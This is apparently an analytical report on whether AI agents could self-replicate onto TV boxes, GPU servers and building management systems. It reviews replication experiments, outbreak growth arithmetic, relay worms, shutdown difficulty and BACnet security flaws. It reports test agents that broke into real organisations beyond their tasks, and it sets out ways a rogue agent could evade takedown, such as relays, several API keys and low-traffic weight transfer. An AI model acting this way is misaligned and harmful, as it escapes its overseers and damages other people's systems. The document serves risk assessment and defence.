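| Getting a model working on unfamiliar hardware | A 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 8 of 9 types | Demonstrated |
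| Finding other devices and copying a model to them | GLM-5.2 did this among eight emulated Android devices | Simulated |
| Getting past a login | The emulated devices did not have one | Assumed |
| Running the directing agent on the devices it takes over | GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server | Assumed |
| Having a reason to spread | The researchers supplied the instruction | Assumed |
| Lasting for weeks among owners who unplug and reset things | The isolated network had no owners | Assumed |

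### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, made the best-known objections. He wrote on X that the experiments hadn't shown self-replication, hacking or agency. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers had told the programs to spread, launched them with their own testing software, and deliberately left the target machines open to anyone. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and argued that it still hadn't demonstrated what its headline suggested.

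His facts are mostly not in dispute. What they imply depends on which claim one has in mind.

The complaint about agency is a good reply to anyone who takes the study as evidence that AI models want to escape, since the models were told to spread. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about how likely an AI is to spread uninvited. But Zhou and Freeman were testing whether models *could* spread, and it is normal to test an ability by asking for it. The complaint also doesn't apply to deliberate release, where a person gives the instruction, as the researchers did.

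The complaint about hacking is stronger, because getting into a device is often the step that stops an intruder, and the researchers had removed it. There are reasons to think somebody could add this step. Many real devices have weak security or none, and Papernot's team built an AI worm that breaks into a range of devices. In tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, the success rate of Anthropic's leading models at hacking and self-copying rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. But small models went wrong when combining steps, so the success rate for the whole sequence is a guess until an experiment joins the break-in to the other steps on cheap hardware.

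Saxton likens the open port to the missing check that let the model on his own board issue a command for a garage light. He concludes that computing power is no longer the hard part, and that the important questions are what a model can reach and whether anything else checks its commands. This is persuasive for a simple set of lights but goes a little too far for a rogue agent, because the smallest agent known to have done the set-up job does not fit on his board.

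Kurtzer's objection about self-replication is correct if one takes the word literally. In the hardware experiment, Qwen installed Llama, and in the network, GLM-5.2 installed a model that could not have replaced it. Neither agent made a working copy of itself that then made another. The researchers' software also started the agents. If it did this for every generation and not just the first, the copies depended on outside help for a step that a real replicator would have to do alone.

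The gap would close if the agent were small enough to install a copy of itself. That is why Zhou and Freeman's forecast is about small models, and the argument relies more on that forecast than on any single experiment.

Other commentators were similarly divided. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*, a technology news site, raised objections like Kurtzer's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, as The Dispute Index reports. These positions are partly compatible, because a test with the obstacles removed is poor evidence that an outbreak is imminent but a sensible way to find out which obstacles still prevent one. Here, those obstacles seem to be logins and the weakness of small models at long tasks.

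### How fast could it spread?

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator made of small models to be slow, with a "doubling time of days". In other words, the number of infected devices would double every few days. Even slow doubling produces large numbers if it continues for long enough. Starting from one device, the number after *t* days is:

devices = 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

It takes about ten doublings to reach 1,000 devices and about twenty to reach a million. The table shows how long this would take at three rates. Three days is an example of what "days" might mean, not a measurement.

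| Doubling time | Time to 1,000 devices | Time to 1 million devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days |
| 3 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 70 days | 140 days |

Most of an outbreak's growth comes at the end. With a three-day doubling time, an outbreak that reached a million devices on day 60 would have had only about 1,000 on day 30 and 32,000 on day 45. A defender who noticed the outbreak and acted in the first month would have far fewer devices to deal with.

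The number of working agents would also be smaller than the number of devices. If each agent needs 15 TV boxes, as the 26-billion-parameter model did, 1,000 devices could run 66 agents and a million could run about 67,000. Together, 67,000 agents would write about 26,000 tokens per second, but each would still write only 0.39 tokens per second.

Real spread would be slower than in the table for several reasons, most obviously because suitable devices would run out. As more of them become infected, a growing share of those an agent finds already have a copy. This has little effect until late in the spread. 量子位 mentions a botnet, Kimwolf, that had over two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. If two million were the total available, the standard formula for growth towards a limit gives one million infections after 63 days instead of 60. Only after that would the spread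 slow dramatically.

Losses matter more. With a three-day doubling time, each infected device infects about 0.23 others a day. If that figure doesn't yet allow for losses, and owners unplug, reset or replace 10% of infected devices each day, the net rate falls to 0.13, the doubling time rises to 5.3 days and the outbreak reaches a million devices after 105 days. If losses reach 23% a day, so that an infected device lasts little more than four days on average, the outbreak stops growing.

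Losses can also end an outbreak by chance while it is still small. In the simplest model of this kind, the probability that a single starting copy and all its descendants die out is the loss rate divided by the copying rate. With the numbers above, that is 0.10 ÷ 0.23, or about 43%. An outbreak that starts with more copies is much less likely to die out by chance.

A group of boxes is more fragile than a single one. If each of 15 boxes has a 5% chance of dropping out on a given day, there is only a 46% chance that all of them last the day. The agent would need spare boxes and a way to bring them in, which means more devices per agent and more work that doesn't help it spread.

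Such slow agents may also not be able to keep up a three-day doubling time. To double, a group of 15 boxes has to take over 15 more. In three days the group can write about 100,000 tokens, which allows roughly 34 actions of 200 tokens for each new box. Failed attempts, including those on boxes that turn out to be secure, use up some of these actions. This might be enough for a model of TV box that the agent has worked on before, because it could reuse most of that work. It looks barely enough for unfamiliar devices, which are the ones a worm would need an AI to take over.

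Moving the weights is easier than it may appear. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could carry the weights with it or download them again from a public site. A 26-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 13 GB, which a connection of 20 megabits per second can transfer in about an hour and a half.

None of these estimates rules out a large outbreak. Under them, the size of an outbreak depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured, especially how long a device stays infected and what share of devices an agent can get into. A moderate change in either could make the difference between an outbreak that reaches a million devices in a few months and one that dies out in its first week.

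### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved. They estimate that if that rate continues, small models will match GLM-5.2 at this kind of task by the end of 2026, though they call the estimate rough.

Zhou and Freeman's forecast is narrower than some of the headlines. They predict that a small model will be able to do what GLM-5.2 did in the simplified test, where every machine had an open port. They add only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". They give no date for a replicator that works against ordinary security.

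Earlier results make the trend believable. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability to self-replicate into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying them onto other computers and staying there for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models of the time and found that they succeeded at many components but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. Zhou and Freeman now describe some models that fit on a desktop PC, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, in almost the same terms.

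The timing is uncertain for two main reasons. First, a trend in general ability may not carry over to replication, because small models tend to improve fastest at short, well-defined tasks and replication is a long one. Second, errors compound across steps, which could make the date earlier or later. If small models already succeed 95% of the time at each step, a little more progress would be enough, but if they succeed 80% of the time, they could improve for some time and still rarely complete the whole task.

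The other reason is that "small" covers a wide range. A 30-billion-parameter model is small next to GLM-5.2 but takes about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it would still need several TV boxes. The forecast could therefore come true for models that run on a good PC or a well-equipped robot, but not for those that run on a single home hub.

A fair check would be to run models of up to 30 billion parameters through the same eight-machine test and see whether any reaches every machine in most trials. A high score on a programming benchmark would be much weaker evidence, since the small models struggled with completing the whole sequence rather than with the separate steps. Running the directing model on the devices themselves would be better still, because it would also answer Kurtzer's complaint about self-replication.

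Even if the small model made exactly the same decisions as GLM-5.2, it would work far more slowly on the 15 TV boxes, because GLM-5.2 had a server to itself. If a server writes 50 tokens per second, which is roughly typical for a large model, a job that takes it one hour of writing would take the TV boxes more than five days.

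## Why would a rogue AI use these devices instead of servers?

A rogue AI that could get a server would have little reason to run on TV boxes. One data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) works hundreds of times faster than a group of household devices. But the devices are numerous and cost a hijacker nothing, and hardly anyone monitors them. An agent that had lost its servers could therefore plausibly run on these devices, though it is more plausible that an agent that still had servers would use the devices as relays.

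### Speed and cost

The 15 TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's study wrote 0.39 tokens per second with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2020, can read about 2,000 GB per second from its memory. It would need to read about 1.9 GB for each token with the model stored at 4 bits per weight, so it could write at most about 1,050 tokens per second. Real hardware is slower than this limit, but even at 27% of it, the worst result in the tests of NVIDIA chips mentioned earlier, the A100 would write about 280 tokens per second, roughly 700 times as many as the boxes.

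Matching that total would take more than 10,000 TV boxes, and each agent running on them would be no faster than before. The comparison also understates the GPU's advantage, because a GPU can fetch the weights once and apply them to many conversations at the same time. One A100 could therefore run dozens of agents with a much higher combined output.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost of renting an A100 at $1–2 an hour. At 280 tokens per second, an A100 produces about a million tokens in an hour, which would take the 15 TV boxes a month. Taking control of the boxes would therefore save a rogue agent only one or two dollars a month, and it would have to find them, break into them and keep them all working.

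| | Rented cloud GPU | Hijacked GPU server | 15 hijacked TV boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with a 26-billion-parameter model | about 280 tokens per second or more | about the same | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Cost to the agent | $1–2 an hour | nothing | nothing |
| Main obstacle | opening and paying for an account | finding one with a usable flaw | getting into enough boxes |
| Reliability | high while someone pays | high until the owner notices | low, since owners unplug things |
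| Who might notice | the cloud company | the owner's technical staff | probably nobody for some time |
| How to stop it | close the account | disconnect and clean the server | reach the owner of each box |

A rogue AI running on a rented GPU might go unnoticed until a payment failed or somebody complained, because thousands of other customers also rent GPUs to run language models. Its weak point is the account, since the cloud company can ask who the customer is and switch the machine off within minutes.

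Running one A100 all month would cost roughly $730–1,460, which isn't much for a capable agent. The security researcher Chris Rohlf notes in his essay *AI Replication* (2024) that a single bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw, can bring in tens of thousands of dollars. When Black and colleagues tested the separate skills needed for replication, the leading models did well at obtaining computing power but had difficulty copying themselves onto it and keeping their access.

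The agents with the most reason to use household devices are therefore those that can't earn or steal much money. But an agent too weak to raise $1,000 a month may also be too weak to assemble and maintain a group of TV boxes.

### Taking over a GPU server

An agent that hijacked a GPU server would get the server's speed without paying rent. To test whether an agent could do this, Air and colleagues built deliberately vulnerable web applications and placed them on machines that could run a large model. The agent had to break into a machine, copy a model and its scaffolding there, and get the copy to answer questions.

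Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%), not counting four runs in which it refused the task. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 (6%). Neither model could copy itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers, so both installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with about 119 GB of files.

Almost all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target machine in every attempt, but it copied the weights across in only eight, and most of those copies never worked. Getting a model to run on someone else's machine was the hard part, and it became much easier over a year.

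Some open-weight models have copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and ran on one A100, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it accepted the task. In a separate demonstration, researchers started it once on a machine in Canada, and it spread without human help to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This is much closer to a full replicator than anything researchers have shown on TV boxes.

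Although one chain succeeded, most of the larger Qwen model's attempts failed. Its success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% when that copy attacked a second machine and 6% at the third. The targets differed, so the decline may be partly because the later flaws were harder to exploit. A worm with similar success rates would need many attempts for each new machine.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find the flaw. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

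Air and colleagues think a worm's main obstacle in the real world would be finding suitable targets, because few servers on the internet have a large enough GPU and fewer still are open to attack. This scarcity is the best argument for using household devices, since a worm that could run on cheap hardware would have far more targets to choose from. Zhou and Freeman similarly say that expensive chips aren't strictly necessary, though they call data-centre GPUs a "clear, high-value target".

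### Break-ins during tests in 2026

AI agents have already broken into real organisations' servers. For example, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026; Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three other organisations, the earliest in April. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases across three companies, including Meta. Cross also mentions a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

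None of these accounts mentions a building management system, a home device or a robot. Anthropic has not named its three organisations, so their networks could have included such a device, but nothing published suggests that they did. Similarly, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates reported incidents in simulations where agents manage cloud systems, use web browsers, work in groups or escape from test environments. In one scenario an agent deleted a cloud environment, and in another an agent made a purchase from a look-alike shop.

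The absence of household devices among the targets is weak evidence about what an escaped agent would do, because Anthropic's models were doing a hacking exercise and had no reason to look for hardware to run on. An agent trying to keep itself running might choose quite different targets.

Two of the three organisations in these incidents told Anthropic that they had not previously detected the activity. If intruders can go unnoticed on company servers, a rogue AI gains less by hiding on household devices.

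### Weak devices as relays

An agent can use both servers and devices. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that does this, built by Papernot's team at Toronto and elsewhere. The team released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for servers, workstations and IoT devices. Five of the machines counted as GPU hosts, and the other 28 had no GPU.

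A copy of the worm on a weak machine can't run the language model, so it sends a description of its situation to a model on a GPU machine, receives the next action and carries it out. If that GPU machine is busy or offline, the request goes to another.

In 15 seven-day runs, the worm placed working copies on an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, but other copies could try again later with a different approach.

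The test conditions favored the worm. Every machine had at least one flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. In the main runs, the worm's reasoning ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, because the team didn't have enough hardware to give each simulated network its own. In a separate experiment, the worm tried to set up its model on a captured GPU machine and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence for relaying is therefore good, but nobody has yet run the whole arrangement on captured GPUs for a week.

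The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of model requests that each target takes. A TV box hosting the model would handle this workload badly. If a target takes 300 requests and the model writes 200 tokens for each, the writing alone would take almost two days per target at 0.39 tokens per second, and many targets would turn out to be secure.

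The same devices could be useful as relays, which don't need much speed. A camera or thermostat inside a building may be able to contact equipment that no outside server can reach. It could also give an agent a way back in after technicians clean the main server.

If defenders disconnected all five GPU hosts, the worm's copies on the other 28 machines would have no model to run on unless they could reach one elsewhere. The main runs never tested this because they used a shared pool. Guan and colleagues go too far when they write that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not stop the worm. A network of relays is harder to stop than one server, but its few powerful machines are obvious first targets.

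That could change. Guan and colleagues expect such worms to have more computing power available as more consumer devices become able to run language models.

### Agents with no weights of their own

Some agents don't need to bring a model with them. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, runs agents using a language model hosted elsewhere, often a commercial one. An agent's instructions, personality and notes are stored in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. A 26-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is roughly 260,000 times larger.

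Such an agent can copy itself by putting its text files on another computer, installing the freely available program and starting it. The new copy has the same instructions and memories. A home hub with 4 GB of memory should be enough for this. The agent could use a leading commercial model instead of one that fits in a TV box, so it would avoid most of the problems that small models have with long tasks.

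In exchange, the agent depends on a company that can refuse to serve it. Each request normally carries a key, a code that identifies the customer to charge. If the provider cancels the key, all copies that use it stop working at once, wherever they are. Providers can also look for many similar agents making requests at all hours, and train their models to refuse to help agents that seem to have no owner. If the agent uses a stolen key, the real customer may notice the bill.

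An agent could respond by using several keys, or by moving to a less careful provider or a company that hosts open-weight models. The Toronto team prevented its worm from using any keys it found on captured machines, but Guan and colleagues say a future worm could use them. Cutting the agent off for good would then require many companies to act together, including competitors and companies in countries with little interest in helping.

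A purely local agent avoids this problem because no provider receives its requests. This is the main reason to host a model on household devices despite their poor speed. An agent might also use a commercial model for as long as it could and keep a small local one in reserve. If it lost its provider, it would continue running on the local model, but would be much less capable.

### Would it be harder to find and shut down?

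Air and colleagues warn that once an agent has left its original machines and begun to replicate, there is "no single off switch". This is true of any large population of independent copies, but it matters more on household devices. A cloud company can disconnect thousands of rented machines from one control panel, whereas the same number of TV boxes would belong to people in different countries, many of whom would not understand a warning or know which box it was about.

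Companies are also better than households at noticing intruders, though they aren't especially fast. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a business to detect an intruder, while making each copy in their experiments took only 30 to 60 minutes. Households have no security staff, so a neglected TV device could stay infected for as long as it kept working.

Sceptics reply that AI models are too large to spread quietly. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself. Other experts in the article expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention.

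This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for smaller ones on GPU servers, because companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size. It mostly fails for TV boxes. If 15 boxes share a 13 GB model, each has to download less than 1 GB, which is less than many films. Each box would then send only about 270 MB a day, assuming 34,000 tokens a day and roughly 8 kilobytes per handover. The pattern of this traffic would be more unusual than the amount, since few TV boxes normally exchange data with the same 14 others day and night.

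Watkins considers criminals with AI tools a more realistic near-term danger than a model roaming the internet by itself. In support of this view, Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. However, in one experiment cited by the Palisade study, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a suitable group of computers.

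AI companies have meanwhile given the danger less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. AI models' measured ability to replicate was rising quickly during this period, so the changes are hard to justify by capability alone. A company might reasonably argue that other dangers, such as deliberate hacking, now come sooner and call for most of the same safeguards.

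### Rohlf's argument and what happened next

In October 2024, Rohlf called the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low" in the short to medium term. He argued that a replicating AI would have to buy computing power or steal it. Legal work might pay for running a model but probably not for training a new one, and crime would bring in more money but attract the police. To steal computing power, the AI would have to find and exploit flaws in distant systems that it couldn't examine from the inside, and Rohlf thought no existing model was good enough at this.

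He also asked why large internet worms had become less common. Software is harder to exploit than it was, companies install updates sooner, and the internet is less uniform, so one flaw exposes fewer machines. Worms are also easy to detect because they repeat the same behaviour wherever they go, and skilled attackers usually prefer to stay hidden.

His claim about skill was out of date within two years. The Toronto worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws became public after its model's training had ended. It worked from the published information. The agents in Chan's report needed even less information, since weak passwords don't require a close study of the target. The variety of machines on the internet also gives less protection against a worm that can change its approach for each one.

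Other parts of Rohlf's argument have held up better. He thought an AI breaking out of its own test environment was a more tangible near-term concern than one attacking distant systems, and the 2026 incidents began with agents reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed. Resources also remain a serious limit, since few GPU servers are exposed. The Toronto worm was noisy in the way he described, leaving repeated patterns that network monitoring could detect, although its makers had chosen not to give it any means of hiding.

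His security points are weaker for household devices, because quick updates and good monitoring protect a well-run company much better than they protect a forgotten TV box. His point about resources is stronger, because an agent that captures the box gets so little computing power.

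## How secure are building management systems?

Many building management systems (BMS) carry out any correctly formed command they receive, whoever sent it. Engineers published a design for a secure version of the main standard in 2019, but few buildings seem to use it. An intruder on the right network can therefore often control a building's equipment just by sending it commands. To use that equipment as a host or relay, an AI would have to run a program on it, which requires a more serious flaw. Researchers have recently found such flaws in several products.

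### Why the weaknesses last

Building devices exchange messages in agreed formats called protocols, and engineers designed the older protocols for closed networks. According to the security company Claroty, facilities staff used to run a BMS without any connection to the public internet. Anyone who could send a command was normally already inside the building, so a lock on the plant room gave much of the protection that a password would. The risks of connecting such systems to other networks have long been known. Holmberg (2003) examined them for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment*.

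Owners connected the equipment anyway because remote management saves money. They rarely replace the equipment, and industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026). A controller from the year of Holmberg's report could therefore still be running in 2033. Small devices also lack the computing power for complex encryption, according to *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026), so a software update could not add it to some of them.

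Installing an update, where one exists, usually requires a restart. Restarting a controller may stop the equipment it runs, and a hospital or data centre has few convenient hours for that. Restarting a BMS server is less of a problem. Umbelino describes a common attitude among engineers as "if it ain't broke, don't touch it". There is some sense in this, because a failed update can leave a building without heating immediately, whereas an unpatched flaw may cause no trouble for years. Many servers also depend on old database software, so fixing one program may mean upgrading several, a problem Green (2026) investigates in *Protecting OT's Inherent Front-End Vulnerabilities*.

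It is also often unclear who is responsible for security. Eberstaller points out in *House of Br1cks* that the people who set up these systems are electricians, not security specialists. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, argues that in rented buildings the landlord may know less about security than the tenant, while the tenant may not realise that the heating system is a risk to its business.

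Outside contractors also need access. DIVD advises owners to give them a VPN, which is an encrypted connection for authorised users, and to stop controllers from reaching other company machines. But contractors sometimes install unrecorded mobile modems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in July 2026 that routine security scans may miss these modems, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). Old logins are a similar problem. The Dutch supermarket's former employee used one from Norway.

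### Commands without a check on the sender

Classic BACnet has no built-in way to prove who sent a message. In the meeting-room example, the server might send the controller a new setpoint of 23 °C. The message specifies the setpoint and its new value, but contains nothing that only the real server could have produced. If a hijacked camera on the same network sent a setpoint of 30 °C, the controller would accept that too.

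Classic BACnet normally has neither authentication, which proves who sent a message, nor encryption, which hides what the message contains. An intruder can therefore read the traffic to learn what equipment a building has and then send commands to it.

The lack of authentication comes from the BACnet standard, so it affects good products as well as bad ones. In *Breaking BACnet*, Krstic (2025) tested commercial controllers from six major vendors and found that they consistently processed network messages without authentication. A message could change a live setpoint and leave no audit trail. Staff might find a room overheated and have no record that anyone had changed the temperature setting.

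Building management systems used to be protected partly because few hackers knew much about their protocols. *A Unified View of IoT And CPS Security and Privacy* (2022) warns against relying on this. It presents a tool that recognises BACnet devices on a network, and explains that anyone who can query a controller can also get details of the devices connected to it and control them. Obscurity is probably an even weaker defence against an AI agent, because manufacturers publish many of their manuals and a language model's training data is likely to include some of them.

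### What BACnet Secure Connect changes

BACnet Secure Connect, or BACnet/SC, adds authentication and encryption. It uses TLS 1.3, which also protects connections to websites (Fisher, Isler and Osborne, 2019, *BACnet Secure Connect*). Each device has a certificate, a small file that proves its identity and is signed by an issuer recognised across the network.

A device joins the network by connecting to a central hub. The device and the hub check each other's certificates, and the connection opens only if both checks succeed. They then encrypt everything they send. The hub passes each message to the device it is meant for, or to all devices if necessary, and a second hub takes over if the first fails. The hijacked camera in the earlier example has no valid certificate, so it could not join the network and its command would not reach the controller.

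The secure version checks which devices may use the network but doesn't check whether their commands are sensible. If an intruder takes over the operator's workstation, the controllers will still accept its commands because its certificate is valid. The hub also becomes a more valuable target, since most of the building's messages pass through it.

Old equipment is another gap. Owners can keep it by adding a router between the secure network and the old one, and Fisher and colleagues say this protects old cabling from outside access through the IP network. It does not protect against someone who can physically reach the cabling. An infected device on the old side would presumably be just as dangerous as before.

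Certificates also expire, and devices will eventually lose their connections if nobody renews them. The protocol does not require devices to check whether an issuer has cancelled a certificate, according to *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026). A stolen certificate might therefore work until it expires, unless the installer has set up such a check.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the buildings that use BACnet/SC, the secure version of BACnet. BACnet International's *BACnet Protocol Expands Dominant Market Share in Latest Market Research Report* says that 77% of projects specify BACnet, up from 64% in 2018, based on research by the firm BSRIA. In January 2023, BSRIA described the secure version as at an "embryonic stage" (quoted in BACnet International's *BACnet Market Adoption*, 2023).

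More recent evidence is patchy. *Learn How BACnet Secure Connect Is Changing System Integration* (2025), which presents products from the supplier Cimetrics, names airports, universities, hospitals and military sites among the users. This shows that demanding customers have adopted the technology, but not how many. Umbelino (2026) found that the use of secure versions of industrial protocols in general was still "remarkably low", and noted that BACnet/SC in practice needs new routers or hubs and certificate management. Most BACnet buildings therefore probably still use the classic version for at least some of their equipment.

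### How many systems are exposed?

The largest survey of BMS security is Claroty's *State of CPS Security 2025* (2025), which covers more than 467,000 devices in 529 organisations. It found that 75% of the organisations had BMS devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. It also found that 69% had BMS devices with flaws used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment.

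The survey's most quoted finding is that 51% of organisations have at least some BMS devices with all of these problems at once: a known exploited flaw, a link to ransomware and an insecure connection to the internet. SecurityBrief US misreported this as half of all building systems being insecurely online. Claroty (2025) adds in a press release that only 2% of the devices in those organisations have this combination. Even if the 2% applied to every device in the survey, it would come to only about 9,300 devices.

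Claroty is also inconsistent about what the 51% is a percentage of. Its blog post implies all 529 organisations, or about 270. Its press release seems to refer only to organisations with known exploited flaws, or about 200. The share of organisations is useful either way, because one badly exposed device can be enough to let an intruder in. But Claroty sells security for these systems, so it has an interest in alarming results, and the organisations it observes are not a random sample.

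Other companies count devices by scanning the internet. Umbelino's company, Bitsight, found about 180,000 addresses a month in 2025 that responded to one of 15 industrial protocols. Modbus, a simple protocol common in factories and buildings, and Niagara Fox, which mainly serves building systems, together accounted for about half of these. Censys counted about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026, 4% more than in 2024, so the total does not seem to be growing quickly. Censys also found slightly fewer exposed Niagara systems in March 2026 than in June 2025.

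Only some of these devices run buildings. An earlier Censys count in Cloud Security Alliance's *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, over half of which used building protocols. If half of the 134,000 hosts worldwide were also building equipment, that would be about 67,000 building devices.

Counts of exposed devices depend heavily on the search method. Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* describes two reasonable searches for exposed industrial equipment in the UK, one of which found about a hundred times as many devices as the other. TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* reports 6,300 exposed devices, 81% of them using BACnet or Fox, within a kilometre of more than 1,000 American data-centre sites. Some of these devices may belong to nearby properties rather than to the data centres.

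Warning the owners of exposed controllers is difficult because researchers may have no way to identify them. About 70% of the hosts that Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records often name only the telecoms company.

Internet scans also miss every system reachable only from inside an organisation. An agent that had already broken into an office computer might find an uncounted BMS on the same network.

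### Recent flaws in building products

LonTalk is an older building protocol that once ran only over its own cables, and the CEA-852 standard carries its messages over ordinary computer networks. In April 2026, Claroty's *The Risky Road Bringing Building Management Systems Online* reported that the standard's authentication is weak. Many devices on the internet have authentication turned off or still use the default key. Claroty also found undocumented commands in Loytec controllers that an attacker could use to interrupt service or change important settings. Loytec's customers include airports, hospitals and data centres, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Claroty flags IP flaws in building management systems*.

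The affected devices are often gateways that translate between several protocols, so an intruder who controls one may be able to control everything connected to it, including equipment that doesn't use LonTalk. Claroty later found a flaw in one such gateway, EnOcean's SmartServer, that let remote attackers run their own commands. EnOcean addressed the flaw and recommends updating to SmartServer 4.6 Update 2. The weakness in the standard is harder to fix because it affects products from more than one manufacturer. Owners can turn on authentication, replace the default key and take the device off the internet, but the authentication method itself remains weak.

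CISA's *Automated Logic WebCTRL Premium Server* (2026) describes three flaws in WebCTRL, a server that supervises whole buildings. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School reported them. One could let a program on the same computer impersonate the WebCTRL service. The other two come from the BACnet protocol. WebCTRL and its controllers may accept forged messages, and an attacker can read and alter data that travels unencrypted. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

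The manufacturer, Automated Logic, tells customers to upgrade to a current version and offers BACnet/SC as the more secure option. It stopped supporting version 7 in January 2023, so owners still using it must buy or install a newer system to get a fix. Upgrading the server probably isn't enough, because the forged messages can also go directly to controllers that still use classic BACnet. Many competing products presumably have the same two BACnet weaknesses but no official warning about them.

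Gjoko Krstic of Zero Science Lab found a more serious set of problems in Aspect, a line of building controllers now owned by the Swiss company ABB. *Project Brainfog* (2025), Black Hat Europe's summary of his conference talk, reports that the lab identified more than 800 vulnerabilities in the product's code, which was about 18 years old and had passed through two company takeovers. Some of the vulnerabilities let an outsider take complete control of the controller without logging in. More than 1,000 buildings worldwide use the system at addresses that anyone on the internet can reach, according to WeLiveSecurity.

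ABB released many fixes, but some treated a symptom and left the underlying cause, which led to more vulnerabilities later. The repairs were still incomplete when CISA published its advisory *ABB Cylon Aspect BMS/BAS* in September 2025. An update removed debugging code, left in the product by mistake, that let attackers bypass the login. Two other flaws, including another authentication bypass, affected every version, and the advisory offered only general precautions against them.

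ABB says owners should never connect Aspect directly to the internet. Krstic replies that the marketing suggested the opposite. ABB's advice is sound, but a warning in a manual is a weak defence for a product its makers introduced as "web-enabled".

A well-designed system can also be insecure if it is poorly installed. In July 2025, ThaiCERT's *Vulnerabilities in Niagara Framework Pose Global Risk to Smart Buildings* described more than 12 flaws in Niagara, the platform on the JACE 9000 supervisory controller. An attacker on the same network could combine them to take full control, especially where encryption was off. Some of Honeywell's Trend IQ4 controllers have control pages that open without a login. Whether the design or the installation is to blame is disputed, though it makes little difference to the building's owner. VPNCentral's *Honeywell Trend IQ4 controllers may expose building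 controls online with no login* reports Honeywell's position that the problem results from incomplete installation.

### Attacks on real buildings

Known attacks on building systems are fairly rare, and none of those described here is known to have involved an AI agent. But they show what a building loses when its automation fails.

In autumn 2016, a flood of internet traffic hit the heating controls of at least two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. The control computers kept restarting in response, so the heating and hot water stayed off. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* gives the dates as late October to 3 November, while Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) gives 3 to 4 November. Maintenance staff did not recognise the cause because they had little or no training in network attacks. The management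 company eventually switched the systems to manual control and put them behind firewalls.

The attackers could stop the heating without taking control of it or knowing anything about boilers. Stopping the traffic was enough to end the problem.

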